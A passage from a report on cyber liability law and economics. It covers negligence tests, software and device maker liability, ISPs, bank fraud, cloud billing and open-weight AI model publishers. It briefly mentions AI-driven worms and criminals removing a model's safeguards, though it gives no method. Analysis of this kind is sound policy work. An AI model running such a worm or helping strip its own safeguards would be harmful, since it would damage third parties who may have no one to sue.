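A state backstop leaves taxpayers with part of the loss from an attack. Courts and legislators can instead put the loss on somebody who could have prevented it. Attackers are the obvious people to hold liable, but they are often abroad, anonymous or broke. If WannaCry's operators had handed over the entire $250,000 they collected, their victims would have recovered about six cents for every $1,000 of damage.

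### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they can't pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such people tend to take too little care, because they can't lose more than they own.

Firms that victims can find and sue may have the same problem. Suppose a breach at a small firm would cost outsiders $100,000, and protection works as in the earlier Gordon and Loeb example. A firm that has to pay for all the harm, and can afford to, spends $7,660 on protection, while one with only $10,000 of assets spends $1,740.

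The legal rule can narrow this gap. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. A firm with $30,000 of assets would spend about $3,740 under strict liability. If courts excused every firm that spent $7,660, this firm would spend that much, because escaping liability is worth the extra cost. In this example, the same is true of any firm with more than about $25,000 to lose.

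Governments can also require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) found that compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful if insurers can't. Such requirements can shut out small firms whose work is worth more than the risk it creates.

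### Weighing a precaution against the harm

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody on board. Under his test, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an insecure camera costs its owner $1 a year in slow connections, and costs strangers $10 a year because criminals use it in attacks. The owner could prevent both losses for $3 a year, but won't spend $3 to save $1. By Hand's test the owner is negligent, since the $3 precaution costs less than the $11 loss it would prevent. But the maker could have fixed the flaw for 20 cents a device. For a million cameras, that is $200,000 once, against $3 million a year if the owners take the precaution. The maker is the least-cost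 avoider and should bear the loss.

Buyers would gain by paying 20 cents more for a camera that saved them $1 a year. They can't tell a secure camera from an insecure one, though, so a maker who adds the fix can't charge for it. A security label might solve that problem. But if the fix cost $2 a year, even informed buyers wouldn't pay for it, although it would still save everyone together $11.

### The owner of a hijacked machine

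Courts seem never to have made a household pay for an attack that criminals launched from its hijacked device. A victim would have to show that the owner owed strangers a duty of care, and that the attack would have done less harm if the owner had been more careful. About 24,000 devices took part in Mirai's attack on Brian Krebs's website. If such an attack cost a website $100,000, each device's share would be about $4, and the attack would have done just as much harm without any one device.

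The security specialist Daniel Geer has argued that users should bear the costs of the insecure code they use, according to The New Republic. One argument for this is that only the owner can unplug an insecure device or choose a safer one, and owners who risked a bill would press makers for better products. But few households can judge how secure a camera is, and a fine large enough to get their attention would far exceed the harm that most of them cause.

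The case for liability is stronger against companies, which employ people to look after their computers. Schneier argues in *Information Security and Externalities* for dividing liability among the software's seller, the attack tool's author, the attacker and the network's owner. He objects that network owners currently bear the whole cost. They do when their own data are stolen, but they escape most of it when criminals use their machines against others.

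### Software and device makers

The European Union has gone furthest in making software companies pay. Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness. Poor cybersecurity or a failure to supply security updates can count as a defect. The manufacturer remains liable even if a criminal exploited the flaw. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

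The directive does not cover most of the losses described in this report, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. If a worm destroyed a family's photographs, the family could sue the maker of the flawed software. A shop could not sue if traffic from hijacked cameras took its website down for a day, and the cameras' owners probably couldn't recover the cost of the extra bandwidth.

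The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with hijacked devices more directly. It requires products to have secure default settings, receive security updates and limit the damage they do to other people's networks. Regulators can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without proving which device harmed which website. Manufacturers had to begin reporting exploited flaws in September 2026, but most of the other duties don't begin until December 2027.

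American law gives victims less recourse. Software licences usually disclaim liability, and courts in many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue hackers but provides no claim for negligent design of hardware or software. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020, but only public officials can enforce that law. The Biden administration proposed shifting liability to software makers in 2023, but Congress has not done so.

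Software makers often reply that nobody can write flawless code. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that this difficulty is a reason for liability, and that careless users won't create enough demand for better code. In Hand's terms, the maker needs to fix only the flaws whose harm would exceed the cost of finding and repairing them. Washington Legal Foundation (2004), arguing against new liability, doubted that lawsuits reliably improve products and pointed out that developers are already liable for some flaws. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) found little sign of agreement on whether negligence or product liability suits software better.

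### When compensation discourages updates

When a vendor has to fix a flaw, users still have to install the update. In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, August and Tunca (2011) compared making the vendor pay for users' losses, making it pay for their updating costs, and setting a security standard. Users who expect compensation have less reason to update, and computers that aren't updated can infect others.

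The simplified model from the ransomware section shows the effect. It again has 100 users, an update that costs $30, an infection that costs $100, and a risk of infection that rises with the share of users who skip the update.

| Who pays | Users who skip the update | Users infected | Cost of updates and infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users pay for everything | 30 | 9 | $3,000 |
| Maker pays half of each loss | 60 | 36 | $4,800 |
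| Maker pays every loss in full | 100 | 100 | $10,000 |
| Maker pays half of each update's cost | 15 | about 2 | $2,775 |

The table leaves out how software makers would respond to liability, and that response is the main argument for making them pay for losses. August and Tunca found that, when makers can invest in security, making them pay for losses can increase that investment and benefit society if attacks are likely enough to come before an update exists. If such attacks are rare, a security standard can work better than either kind of liability.

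Attackers now exploit new flaws much sooner than they used to, so updates often arrive too late. This strengthens the case for making vendors pay for losses. Vendors could still refuse to compensate people who ignored an update for a month, which would preserve most of users' incentive to install it.

### Internet providers

In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) argued that providers should bear some liability for malicious software that spreads through their networks. Their argument applies when the culprits are out of reach, when victims can't settle the matter by contract in advance, and when somebody else is well placed to detect or discourage the wrongdoing. In a shorter version, Lichtman compared providers with bars that serve drunk drivers and people who lend their cars to bad drivers. Courts sometimes hold such bars and lenders liable.

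Providers are nevertheless largely immune in the United States. A 1996 law protects online services from liability for what their users send. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the law barred a man from suing AOL for failing to stop another customer from crashing his computer with a malicious signal. Rustad and Koenig (2005), in *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, complained that this immunity created an ideal legal environment for online criminals.

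In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, Hamdani gave the main economic argument for caution, which is that a provider doesn't receive the full value of what its customers do online. Suppose a provider earns $60 a year from a customer who would lose another $400 of benefit without the connection. If the provider were liable for $100 a year of harm from the customer's infected camera, it would do better to drop the customer, destroying $460 of value to prevent $100 of harm. CCIA, an industry group, makes a similar complaint in *Online Safety*, describing suits against intermediaries as "kill the messenger" litigation.

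Quarantine weakens this objection, because it lets a provider deal with an infection without dropping the customer. If a quarantine costs $10, the provider in the example would choose it over losing $60. The law could encourage that choice by making a provider liable only if it ignores a warning about an infected customer. In a 2008 report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, Ross Anderson and three colleagues proposed fixed damages for providers that were slow to remove infected machines. Victims would then not have to prove how much harm each machine did. Customers could insist on reconnection if they accepted liability themselves.

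### What bank cards show

Bank-card fraud also involves a distant thief, a customer whose credentials are stolen and a company that runs the system. American law limits a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. Debit-card holders can lose more the longer they wait to report a theft, which gives them some reason to check their statements. As described earlier, Anderson found less cash-machine fraud where the bank bore the burden of proof.

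In October 2015, card companies changed their rules in the United States so that the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop generally fell on whichever of the bank and the shop had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell by about three-quarters in just over three years. Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. In Britain, where banks and shops had adopted chips a decade earlier, card fraud by telephone, post and internet more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, though people were also shopping online much more.

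Britain extended liability to bank transfers in October 2024. Banks must now reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The receiving bank holds the money mule's account, so the rule gives it a reason to close such accounts. Closing them makes it harder to move stolen money through mules, the stage that Herley considered the main limit on bank theft.

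Business customers get much less protection. Under American state law, a firm generally bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer if its bank used commercially reasonable security in good faith. In 2012 a federal appeals court found a Maine bank's security inadequate after thieves took about $588,000 from a construction company. Two years later, another appeals court ruled for a bank whose customer had lost $440,000 after turning down a safeguard that required two employees to approve each payment.

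The evidence supports putting losses on banks, but none of it comes from a controlled comparison. Banks also had an advantage that device makers lack, because all card payments pass through a few networks that identify who took part, record the fraud and can collect from members by contract.

### Stolen cloud and AI accounts

Cloud companies have much the same advantages over their customers, but their contracts usually put the loss on the customer. Amazon's standard cloud agreement makes customers responsible for everything done through their accounts, whoever does it, unless Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. A customer whose key is stolen therefore depends on the company's goodwill.

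Companies have not been consistent about reducing or cancelling these bills. In February 2024 the web host Netlify billed the owner of a small website $104,500 after a flood of traffic. Its staff offered to cut the bill to 5% of that amount, and its chief executive cancelled it after the owner's complaint spread online. The same year, strangers' badly configured software sent nearly 100 million requests in a day to one developer's private Amazon storage, and Amazon billed him more than $1,300. Amazon cancelled the bill as an exception, and stopped charging for such unauthorized requests after he wrote about it. The Mexican developers say Google offered them no reduction. Customers whose complaints attract no attention may do worse than these cases suggest.

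If serving the requests costs 40% of the list price, as assumed earlier, cancelling the Mexican developers' $82,314 bill would cost Google only about $33,000. Google can see traffic across all its customers, notice when an account's use jumps several hundredfold, and set a spending cap by default.

However, the customer controls the key, and a company that always paid would attract false claims from people who had used the service themselves. A strict spending cap could also shut down a shop's website on its busiest day. One compromise, based on the business-banking cases, would have the company bear any loss above a default cap, while customers who raised the cap would accept the extra risk.

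### Publishers of open-weight models

No AI company can stop a worm that runs an open-weight model by closing an account, so victims may look to the company that published the model for compensation. The Trump administration has relied on existing liability law instead of new AI safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports legal experts' warnings that this law may not be strong enough and that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent does harm. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

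A criminal's worm raises a different problem, because its operator intends the crime but may be impossible to find. Several American proposals would make AI developers liable in some circumstances, but differ in whether they would cover such a worm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, released in December, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and a draft from Representative Lori Trahan called the CLAIM Act. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, has written two model bills for American states.

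| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Would it cover a criminal's worm? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | The model takes unintended actions against third parties | Probably not, since the operator intends the attack |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | The developer fails to put reasonable limits on the model's hacking skills | Perhaps, depending on what limits are reasonable |
| CLAIM Act draft | The model causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Depends on the treatment of deliberate misuse |
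| Model bill on product liability | The model is defective, unless somebody else substantially altered it | Depends on whether removing safeguards counts as altering it |
| Model bill on strict liability | The model causes a catastrophe | Only if the damage is catastrophic |

None of these proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and its sponsors describe it as a minimum that states could exceed, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). California's 2025 AI safety law lost its liability provisions before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes calls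 to revive the idea. The EU's new product liability rules cover AI software, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The argument for holding a model's publisher liable is that only the publisher can test the model before release, and nobody can recall it afterwards. A worm also carries its model, so investigators might identify the model from a captured copy even if they never find the operator.

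Publishers of open-weight models can argue that a criminal would have used another model. A court judgment would also be hard to enforce against a foreign company, such as the Chinese publisher of GLM-5.2, and a university laboratory might be unable to pay one. Open-weight models also help defenders, but a publisher who gives a model away earns nothing directly from that help.

Under Hand's test, whether leaving out safeguards is negligent seems to depend heavily on how well they survive tampering. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of powering a worm that does $4 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $4 million a year. If safeguards cost $2 million a year and criminals can easily remove them, they might cut the risk by only a tenth, which would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, and leaving them out would not be negligent. If better safeguards at the same cost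 survived tampering and cut the risk by 60%, they would prevent $2.4 million of expected harm, and leaving them out would be negligent.

### What changes when attacks cost nothing

Attacks that spread from victim to victim increase the harm a careless owner does to strangers, so courts should expect owners to take more precautions. Suppose an $800 precaution cuts the chance that criminals capture a machine by five percentage points, and a capture costs the owner $10,000. The precaution saves the owner only $500. But if each captured machine leads to half a further capture on average, later victims lose another $10,000 between them. The precaution then saves $1,000 in total, more than it costs, so skipping it is negligent. If each captured machine leads to 0.9 further captures on average, the precaution saves $5,000. A court would need to know how fast the worm was spreading, and the victims'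 lawyers are unlikely to have that information.

Free repeated attempts can have the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker can try six ways into a firm at no cost, each with a 50% chance of success, and a breach costs the firm $10,000. Closing one way in costs $500 but lowers the chance of a breach only from 98.4% to 96.9%, which reduces the expected loss by about $156. A firm that left all six open can argue that closing any one of them would hardly have helped. But closing all six would cost $3,000 and reduce the expected loss by about $9,840. A court that examines one missing precaution at a time might excuse a firm that took none. A list of required measures, like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, avoids this problem.

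Proving causation is harder with a worm than with a simple flood of traffic. The worm might enter one company with a password from a second, while its model runs on a third company's GPU. Each of the three could argue that the worm would have found another route, and in the Toronto tests it often succeeded after failed attempts. Courts have sometimes divided liability among defendants when nobody could prove which one caused the harm. In the best-known American example, from 1980, a court allowed a claim that would hold drug companies liable in proportion to their sales of the drug. A court would have no similar way to divide liability among the owners of captured computers unless investigators could recover the worm's records.

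What counts as reasonable care will also change as defensive tools improve. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Hand held that a whole industry could be careless, so following common practice is not a complete defence. If an AI tool can find and repair a flaw for a few dollars, a firm that leaves it unrepaired will find it harder to defend itself in court than it would have in 2020.

Some victims will still have nobody to sue. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits with two alternatives for harm by AI agents. Companies could get immunity in return for measures such as outside audits, or a no-fault scheme could compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The United States already has a fund for cleaning up toxic waste when the polluter has vanished or can't pay.

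A flat levy on every device would raise money for such a fund but give makers no reason to improve security. If the levy were $1 and applied only to cameras that failed a basic security test, a maker who could fix the flaw for 20 cents per camera would fix it.
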